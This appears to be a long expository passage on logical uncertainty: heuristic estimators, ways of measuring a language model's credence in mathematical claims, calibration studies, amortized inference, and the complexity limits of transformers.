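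The credence of 0.1 in a given digit of pi has a different, mostly statistical basis, because no one has proved that pi is normal. *Digits of pi* (Roba and Podnieks, 2025) describes a test that Peter Trueb ran in 2016 on about 22.5 trillion decimal digits. If the digits were independent and equally likely, the frequency of each would have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.00000006. The ten observed frequencies were between 1.5 standard deviations below 0.1 and 1.9 above it. Trueb also found that the frequencies of all two-digit and three-digit blocks were consistent with pi being normal.

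Roba and Podnieks are more sceptical. They point out that the variance of the ten frequencies was about 25% larger than expected, but with only ten frequencies, chance alone would typically move that figure by nearly 50%. They also kept a running total of the digits of each of twelve constants and compared it with the expected 4.5 per digit. For seven constants, including pi, the total stayed mainly on one side of the expected value over the first billion digits (ten billion for pi). They see this as a departure from random behaviour.

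For seven of the twelve constants, the running total of the digits spends at least 90% of the time on one side of its expected value. That looks like weak evidence against randomness, because successive totals share most of their digits. A long random sequence has about a 41% probability of producing the same pattern, so about five constants in twelve would show it by chance, and seven is unremarkable.

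These tests all stop far short of position 10^100. Applying the credence of 0.1 there also requires assuming that nothing in the definition of pi favours some digits at remote positions. This assumption is open to revision in the same way as the estimates about primes.

### Requirements for a heuristic estimator

Formal logic has exact rules for checking proofs, but no such rules exist for heuristic arguments. While at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed looking for some, which ARC hopes to use to estimate the probability of rare failures in neural networks. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and accepts or rejects it. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and always return a best guess, written G(Y | Π). If Y is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is a credence in the claim.

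Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before any digits are calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

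The 2022 paper lists six requirements:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments are present.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
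- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Simple estimation rules can fail even in small cases. One such rule takes the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more about them. The rule then assigns a credence of 1/2 to each of the four combinations of values, so the credences add up to 2 instead of 1. A bettor could guarantee a profit against anyone holding those credences (a Dutch book).

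A requirement that every argument improve the estimate is deliberately left off the list. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so that the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which true facts to present can exploit this. For some infinite sums, they can push the estimate as high or as low as they like.

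### Why nobody has found one

In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, works through a calculation while keeping track of selected correlations and setting the rest to 0. It can break the requirement about proofs. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, let X and Y have covariance 0.9, and let Y and Z also have covariance 0.9. If the unknown covariance of X and Z is set to 0, the estimate of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

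6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square cannot be negative. In this case there is a natural repair, which is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance and get 0.42. For similar problems with more variables, the authors know of no repair that runs in a reasonable time. Replacing every negative answer with 0 would discard information and break the rule about sums.

The 2024 paper adds the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version, iterated estimation, requires

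G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. In the example with square roots, before anyone works out the first digit, the best estimate of what the next estimate will be is 90. This is the martingale property applied to arguments. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in an estimate to be uncorrelated with any estimate based on the same arguments or some of them. If there were a correlation, the estimator could use it to improve its answer.

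These conditions are hard to use as tests, because a program might satisfy iterated estimation by recognising when it is asked about its later estimates and repeating its current one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried requiring errors to average out over a known distribution of problems. For products of correlated normal variables, they proved that finding an accurate linear combination of simple estimates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. For the permanent of a matrix (a determinant without the minus signs), the accurate linear combination sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents cannot be negative. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

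ARC has since moved to narrower problems in which estimates can be compared with random sampling. Sampling is impractical for very rare events, since telling a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) takes about 2^256 samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives algorithms that estimate the average output of simple neural networks with random weights without running them on sample inputs. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms. No method can yet turn the argument for Goldbach's conjecture into a credence, so testers who want a reference answer for an open claim still have to judge the argument themselves.

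Christiano, Neyman and Xu explain that a logical inductor would not revise its credence in a conjecture when it noticed a good heuristic argument, but it would eventually learn to trust such arguments if their predictions kept proving accurate. They suggest that a neural network trained to predict whether mathematical statements are true might learn to make good heuristic estimates in the same way, without anyone writing down the rules.

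## How a language model's credence is measured

To measure a language model's credence in a claim, a tester must first choose a way to get a number out of the model, a step that researchers call elicitation. A logical inductor doesn't need this step because its credences are its prices. Four elicitation procedures are common, and they can give very different credences in the same claim.

### Four measurements of one claim

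For example, the claim that 487 × 629 = 306,323 is true, but a small model that has to respond without working out the product is logically uncertain about it. The figures below for this claim are invented.

To get a token probability, the tester enters the claim followed by "True or false?" and runs one forward pass. Suppose the network puts 0.56 on "True", 0.07 on "true", 0.21 on "False", 0.10 on "Probably" and 0.06 on unrelated tokens. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three rules for turning these probabilities into a credence. The first uses the probability of "True" alone, 0.56, but ignores "true", which means the same thing. The second adds the two to get 0.63, but the probabilities for and against the claim then total only 0.84. The third divides by that total, giving 0.63/0.84 = 0.75. This still discards "Probably",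 which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to include it.

A tester can ask the model to state its credence as a percentage. If the model writes "95%", the tester records a credence of 0.95. Some testers offer words in place of numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The system usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question may produce "90%" the next time.

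Repeated sampling uses the randomness in a model's replies to measure its credence in an answer. The tester asks "What is 487 × 629?" in 100 separate conversations and counts the replies that give 306,323. If there are 38, the credence is 0.38. This share depends on a setting called temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, they have 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. Keeling and Street think T = 1 is the least arbitrary choice because developers typically train models at that value, but they add that nobody has explained why the shares at T = 1 should match the model's credences. If a model made the same mistake every time, this method would assign it a credence of 1 in a wrong answer.

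A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, meaning the numbers its layers compute while processing text. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52." In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, each layer represents a token by 4,096 numbers. They took this vector at the final full stop, subtracted the average over the training equations to get h, and fitted weights w so that

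p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

was high for true equations and low for false ones. They used 700 labelled equations for fitting and 300 for testing. Applied to the claim about 306,323, such a probe might give 0.70.

The four results are then 0.75, 0.95, 0.38 and 0.70. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the true-or-false question displays the product, and checking that 306,323 has a plausible size and the right last digit is easier than computing it. The stated 95% may mean very little, since *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

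*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three of the procedures on five small Qwen2.5 models, using trivia and mathematics questions. On the 842 questions with all three measures, the models were right 28% of the time, so assigning 28% confidence to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.202 (lower is better). After recalibration, stated confidence scored 0.171, a probe 0.152 and agreement among ten samples 0.147. All three measures carried information about whether an answer was right, and stated confidence carried the least.

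Probes can also be unreliable on logical and mathematical statements. Poulis and colleagues could separate the activations for true and false equations containing one operation, but those for equations with two or three operations largely overlapped. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. In some early layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated sentences almost perfectly backwards, so it had learned a feature of the wording rather than truth.

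Results for simple addition are more encouraging. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on sums such as 327 + 471 in the model Gemma 2 2B. The probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, on a set where the model got that digit wrong about half the time. Probes could read the two addends by layer 5 but could read the correct sum only much deeper in the network, which suggests that they were not simply doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model fails to use fully in its output.

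### The first tests on arithmetic

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of probability that a model's answer is right. Suppose GPT-3 answers 897 to "What is 952 − 55?" The answer logit is the probability the model gives to the tokens "897", adjusted for length. The indirect logit is the probability it gives to "True" when the tester adds a true-or-false question after the answer. The verbalized probability is the confidence the model states when asked, such as "61%" or "medium". The answer logit is misleading when a question has many correct answers. A model asked for any prime below 208 could be sure of giving a correct one while putting a low probability on each of the 46 possibilities.

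Their test set, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic task, including multiplication, rounding and remainders. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, using its accuracy on each type of question as the target. They then changed the question type. One new set had several correct answers per question and was much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% in training. The other consisted of multiplication and division. The Brier scores were:

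| Measure | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability, trained | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer logit, untrained | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Indirect logit, trained | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Lin and colleagues concluded that verbalized probability remained moderately calibrated. That conclusion seems fair for the first set, where verbalized probability beat the alternatives, although always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. It seems generous for multiplication and division, where verbalized probability did no better than a constant prediction and worse than both token measures. The training targets were also coarse, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. The training therefore rewarded recognising hard types of question more than judging individual answers.

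Later studies disagreed about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on how token confidence is measured. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC for stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Which measure did better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

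### Three quantities under one name

A model's "confidence" can mean its credence that a claim is true, that its own answer is right, or that it could settle the question if it tried. For the claim that the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 7, a sensible model gives 0.1 to the claim, 0.9 to its own answer "no", and almost 0 to its chance of working out the digit. For the claim that 487 × 629 = 306,323, a model that has not started calculating might give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.99. Recording the 0.99 as the model's credence in the claim would be a serious mistake.

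Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used two measures, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. P(True) assesses an answer the model has already generated, and P(IK) predicts whether the model knows an answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) separates these two kinds of judgment with two prompts. The first gives only the problem and has the model estimate, without solving it, how likely it is to succeed. The second adds the model's answer and has the model estimate how likely that answer is to be correct.

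When a model is asked to estimate its chance of solving a problem, it is hard to stop it from starting on the problem first. The prompt in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) includes the warning, "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task." In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) switched off reasoning for their single-step tests, since a reasoning model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden chain of thought before giving its estimate. They asked models for their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. This result gives little evidence about the models' credences in mathematical claims, and a model's confidence can also differ before and after thinking.

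Models may favour answers they have written, so their confidence in an answer can differ from their credence in the claim it makes. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and was biased towards their own wrong answers. To measure credence in the claim itself, it is safer to present the claim without saying who proposed it, and to ask about its negation in a separate conversation.

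### How format, wording and order change the number

Ghosh and colleagues asked models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass earned 0. If a model's credence in its answer is p, the expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so the model should answer whenever p is above 2/3. The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on 26.8% of those questions. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that both formats ranked the questions in the same order.

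The scale on which a model reports its confidence also affects the measurement. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence reported on a 0–20 scale separated right from wrong answers more efficiently. A model that mostly chooses among three round numbers cannot express the difference between a 1 in 61 and a 1 in 19 chance that a large number is prime.

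The order of the options in a question can affect a model's probabilities more than the numbers do. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes someone drawing from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The right probability for red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. GPT-4o-mini often favoured whichever colour came first in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B often favoured the one that came second. These are probabilities of the next word, not credences in a claim, but measuring credences from the token probabilities of two listed options risks the same biases. A bettor could also profit if the model's credences differ between phrasings of the same question.

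Larger models' stated confidence appears to vary less under small changes of wording. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two versions of a confidence request on 100 questions, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly robust to changes in the prompt, though less so for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The very low correlations in the Qwen2.5 tests are probably due to both the small size of the models and the large differences between the formats. Scores from two wordings can correlate highly even if one set is 20 points higher throughout, so a high correlation does not show that either set is calibrated.

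### Whether the numbers are beliefs

Keeling and Street defend three claims about attributing credences to language models. Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean these attributions literally. Researchers say they want models to be honest, which assumes that a model has some confidence that its reports could misstate. Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but not that this information works as a degree of belief. Their epistemic claim is that the usual measurements may fail to track credences even if models have them, so the attributions could be generally false.

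Random variation in stated percentages is the easiest problem to deal with, since a tester can average many replies. Dependence on the prompt is harder, because averaging over prompts requires deciding which ones count. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) adds evidence from conversations in which a user questions, accepts or corrects a model's short factual answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, the likelihood of the answer's tokens often rose, and P(True) barely moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer. A probe's output rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. Tran argues that measures that respond to different things in the same conversation cannot all estimate one underlying confidence. The argument is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, but the probe result did not hold up on new questions for four of the other models.

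Evidence from stronger models points the other way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 prompts to each model about every case, three asking for a probability judgment and 13 for a decision. They then tried to explain all the responses to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, requiring the chance of a "yes" decision to rise with z:

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

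where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). For the most capable models, a z inferred from some responses ranked the others correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. One stated probability alone provided over 90% of this predictive power in the best models. Weaker models often demanded a higher z for a bet than for an equivalent decision in other words, an effect largely absent in the strongest.

Smolin and Wilder studied uncertainty about the world, using cases about kidney disease, a social deduction game and survey experiments. A single z per model may fit mathematics less well, because a few lines of calculation can move a credence from 0.5 to 1. Even in their cases, the chain of thought before the question accounted for about half the variation in two models' stated probabilities for the same case. A credence in a mathematical claim is therefore better attributed to a model together with the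 text it has written so far.

Two claims with the same measured probability can also differ in how firmly a model holds them. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad used probes to estimate how often a belief survives when combined with other statements the model does not reject. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs of similar probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein set four conditions for attributing belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A single stated percentage cannot establish all four.

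Most tests of logical uncertainty can be run without settling this debate. A tester can treat the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for extracting a number as one forecaster and check its calibration. Brier scores and Dutch books apply to this forecaster as they would to a person. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, similarly calibrates phrase probabilities against cases with known answers, without claiming access to a model's "true belief". Claims about honesty cannot be tested this way, because they assume a credence that exists apart from the report. A calibration result also applies only to the procedure that produced it, so a model that is well calibrated on multiplication when asked for a percentage may be badly calibrated when the tester reads the probability it assigns to "True".

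## Amortized inference as a substitute for deduction

A language model can assign a credence to 487 × 629 = 306,323 after a single forward pass, without carrying out the multiplication. One explanation is amortized inference, in which a network learns from many solved problems to approximate the result of a slow calculation in one quick step. The name comes from accounting, since developers spread the large one-time expense of training over every later question.

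### From solved problems to a quick guess

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) contrasted amortized inference with memoryless algorithms, which take as long to answer a question the second time as the first. They suspected that people reuse earlier answers, and tested this with a story about bribed army officers. In the story, the general defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if the immediate superior defects and 0.3 otherwise. One group of 73 people first judged whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what two subordinates did. Later they answered a harder question about the general, for which the earlier judgment was a useful step.

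Gershman and Goodman used Bayes' theorem to predict each person's later answer from their earlier one. The predictions correlated with the actual answers at 0.28. In a second group of 73 people, who saw the harder question first, the correlation was −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. The first correlation is modest, but people in a separate experiment also answered the harder question faster when the easier one had come first.

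A neural network does its reusing through its weights. In the method that *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) describes, y stands for the data in a problem, x for the unknown quantity and p(x | y) for the correct probabilities. A network with weights φ outputs its own probabilities q(x | y; φ). Training looks for the weights that minimise the average discrepancy over a distribution D of problems:

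E over y from D of KL[q(x | y; φ) ‖ p(x | y)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Once trained, the network can respond to a new y in one pass.

Deduction differs from the usual applications in one respect. When a doctor infers a disease from symptoms, the correct answer may itself be a probability such as 0.7. For a claim that the axioms prove or refute, the correct answer is 1 or 0, so any credence in between is due to the network's limits. Suppose that 100 training claims produce the same activations and that 70 of them are true. The network has to give all 100 the same credence q, and its Brier score on them is

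0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.7. At best, then, an amortized credence is the frequency of truth among training claims that the network cannot tell apart.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls any short correct answer from a well-trained model amortized inference, but says this is an analogy because the training does not fit a probability distribution in the technical sense. The term fits better when developers train a model on claims with known truth values, because training then compares the model's credence with the exact answer.

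### Multiplying without multiplying

Some facts about 487 × 629 are easy to compute. The last digit depends only on 7 × 9 = 63, and the last two only on 87 × 29 = 2,523. Rounding to 490 × 630 = 308,700 gives the approximate size. When divided by 9, 487 and 629 leave remainders of 1 and 8, which can be found by adding up their digits, so the product leaves a remainder of 8. The hundreds digit takes more work because it depends on six products of single digits and on carries from two columns.

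Suppose a network can place the product within 1% of its true value, between 303,260 and 309,386. Each further fact about the product leaves fewer candidates. The credences below assume that the remaining candidates are equally likely.

| What the network has worked out | Candidates left | Credence in 306,323 |
|---|---|---|
| Size within 1% | 6,127 | 0.0002 |
| Also the last digit | 613 | 0.002 |
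| Also the last two digits | 61 | 0.016 |
| Also the remainder after dividing by 9 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Also the remainder after dividing by 11 | 1 | 1 |

A well-trained network that can work out only the last two digits should spread its probability over 61 numbers ending in 23. Assigning a probability of 0.9 to one of them would be overconfident, even if that number turned out to be right.

With true-or-false questions, the right credence also depends on where the false claims come from. Suppose half the training claims are true, and the false ones replace the product with a random number from the 1% range. Only 60 of the 6,126 wrong numbers end in 23, so a network that checks size and the last two digits should give a claim that passes both checks a credence of

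1 / (1 + 60/6,126) ≈ 0.99.

Its Brier score on such claims, including those that fail a check, is about 0.005.

If a tester instead creates false claims by changing only the hundreds digit, they all pass both checks, so the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to true and false claims alike. Its weights are the same as in the first test, but its Brier score rises to 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every claim.

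### Three sources of error

The example can be put in general terms. Let B(q, D) be the expected Brier score of the trained network q on claims from the training distribution D. Let q* be the best network of the same size and design, and D′ the distribution of claims in the test. Then

B(q, D′) = B(q*, D) + [B(q, D) − B(q*, D)] + [B(q, D′) − B(q, D)].

B(q*, D) is the error due to limited capacity, which would remain even with perfect training. The first bracket is the error due to limited training, and the second is the change in error due to unfamiliar inputs. If the network in the example has room for only two checks and uses them as well as possible, limited capacity accounts for 0.005, limited training for 0 and unfamiliar inputs for 0.485.

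Researchers on image models divide the error differently. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) gives the formula

inference gap = approximation gap + amortization gap.

The approximation gap is the error that remains after fitting the best permitted distribution to each problem separately, because the permitted distributions are too simple. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one network for all problems. A single number can express any credence in a yes-or-no claim, so the approximation gap is zero for such claims, and all the error on familiar ones is an amortization gap.

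Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). The gaps were about equal for images of handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was larger for pictures of clothing and much larger for small colour photographs. A larger network mainly reduced the amortization gap. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network with too much capacity generalises worse to new data. Both papers concern images, so they are better evidence for the distinction between the gaps than for the size of either gap in language models.

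In arithmetic, Sun and colleagues' probes successfully read correct digits from a model's internal activations when its answers were wrong. This suggests that better use of the same network could remove some of the error.

People also make errors on unfamiliar inputs. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) explain some well-known biases by supposing that people learn a quick method of inference suited to the questions they usually meet. They could control whether people gave too little weight to new evidence or to prior probabilities by changing the mix of questions in an experiment. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points out that amortized inference also makes answers to different problems correlated, because the problems share computations. For example, a network with one faulty rule for carrying may get thousands of multiplication problems wrong.

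### What one pass cannot compute

Theorists describe a forward pass of a transformer, the standard design for language models, as a circuit. The class TC0 contains problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1). Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how much different versions of the transformer can compute.

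TC0 includes multiplication and division of whole numbers of any length, so it also includes divisibility. Circuits can work out all the carries in parallel, even though carrying looks like a serial process. The theory therefore does not explain why language models make mistakes in long multiplication. The likely reasons are the models' limited size and the solutions training happens to find.

Following a chain of implications is a better example of a serial task. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) considers two separate chains of arrows, listed in scrambled order. The task is to find where the chain from a given starting point ends, much as someone might trace what a premise finally implies. No transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for chains of every length if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of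 the input length. The two endpoints are easy to spot because no arrow leaves them. A network that can only spot the endpoints should give each a credence of 0.5.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach. One of the paper's tasks resembles tracking five cups through a series of rearrangements. It has 60 possible final arrangements and a ceiling of 1/60, which is no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the current arrangement after each step solved the task at every length from 8 to 128 steps, but their accuracy fell to the guessing rate when the researchers erased this record. Models trained without writing intermediate steps did well on short inputs and failed on long ones, and more layers let them handle longer inputs before failing.

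In a single pass on a long input, a well-trained model should assign each of the 60 arrangements a credence of about 0.017. If it then writes out the steps, it should raise one credence to 1 and lower the others to 0.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on two sets of competition math problems fell by 0.52 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence that the problems need serial steps, because nobody knows their ceilings and a model trained to rely on a chain may do badly without one for other reasons. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. The last pass apparently only has to find the answer in a finished text.

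In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 20.6% with intermediate steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026).

### What written steps add, and what the limits assume

Each token in a chain of thought comes from another quick pass, so a reasoning model still relies on amortized inference at every step. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that, when the number of steps is polynomial in the input length, the problems transformers can solve are exactly those in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps allowed enlarges the set of solvable problems.

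These results describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) considers only procedures that a transformer can learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. With standard positional encodings and a fixed vocabulary, these procedures stay within TC0 even with a chain of thought. Allowing the vocabulary to grow removes this limit.

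The limits depend on different assumptions:

| Limit | Assumption |
|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC0 | None, for fixed depth and logarithmic precision |
| One pass cannot follow implication chains of every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| A chain of polynomial length cannot find every short proof | P ≠ NP |
| Attention takes roughly quadratic time in the length of the text | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |

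The 1/60 ceiling in the cup-like task also depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. The task is in NC1, so if the two classes were equal, a shallow circuit could solve it every time. With constant precision, the assumption is unnecessary because one pass stays within AC0, which lacks majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 is smaller than NC1.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He wrote that P ≠ NP is compatible with neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. This matters for amortized inference, which aims for good average performance on a particular distribution.

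The proof of the last limit in the table relied on a hypothesis that has since been refuted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether certain logical formulas can be made true, takes exponential time. Its strong form made a sharper claim about similar problems with longer clauses. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song assumed the strong form to prove that, for large enough inputs to the attention calculation, no algorithm can approximate attention much faster than quadratic time. OpenAI refuted both hypotheses in October 2026. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results that relied on them are not necessarily false, but now need another argument. The TC0 results rely on neither hypothesis.

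### Algorithms or collections of shortcuts

A network that multiplies correctly might have learned a general method or many rules that each cover some cases. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a general method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 60 + 70 gives 17. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. It had learned to represent numbers as angles and to add them with trigonometric identities such as

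cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about pretrained language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raise the probability of matching answers. The models did arithmetic by combining many such rules.

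The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a collection of shortcuts can amount to an exact method if it has no gaps. In the multiplication example, approximate size, two final digits and two remainders determine the product completely. For credences, the important thing is how a network behaves where there is a gap. The network that checks only size and final digits assigns 0.99 to an answer even when its hundreds digit is wrong.

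Models tend to fail more often on longer problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* recounts 2021 tests of OpenAI's Codex that used programs built from simple text operations. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. This fits a model whose rules fail a little more often at every step, but an exact method with unreliable steps would produce the same decline.

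Early failures have been a poor guide to what later models can do. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to multiply large numbers and that systems were far from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he had not imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years. Amortized inference therefore plausibly explains a model's first guess and the individual steps in its reasoning, but models that write and check long proofs are also doing deduction.

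### Training compared with logical induction

A logical inductor learns patterns in settled claims and uses them to predict unsettled ones. A network trained on the outputs of many slow programs might learn the same kind of pattern. If no rule within its capacity predicts better, a well-trained network should use the fraction of similar claims that are true as its probability, much as a logical inductor does with pseudorandom claims.

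Training, however, gives no guarantee against exploitation. A bettor who knows that the network doesn't check the hundreds digit can sell it tickets for 98 cents each. Each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true, and half of the claims are true, so the bettor gains 48 cents per ticket on average. With fixed weights, the network will keep buying. A logical inductor would lose money at first, but its prices would have to change as the results came in.

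Open problems are unfamiliar inputs almost by definition, because correct labels exist only for settled claims. If 80% of the settled conjectures in some field are true, the proportion among the open ones could still be very different, since those have resisted every attempt to settle them. A logical inductor also learns only from proofs that have already appeared. Its guarantee for sequences of theorems covers theorems with very long proofs, but only in the limit.

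The labels also differ, because a language model first trains on human text, where the target is whatever somebody wrote next, true or not. Before October 2026, that text included many papers that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and none that refuted it. A high credence in the hypothesis would have matched most experts' opinion, even though the hypothesis was false.

Rewarding correct answers to checkable problems gives better labels, but it does not by itself reward sensible credences. Suppose 60% of the claims that a model cannot tell apart are true, and it answers "true" with probability r. Its expected reward is

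0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r,

which is highest at r = 1. The reward pushes the probability of "true" towards 1, although the right credence is 0.6. Other kinds of fine-tuning can correct for this.

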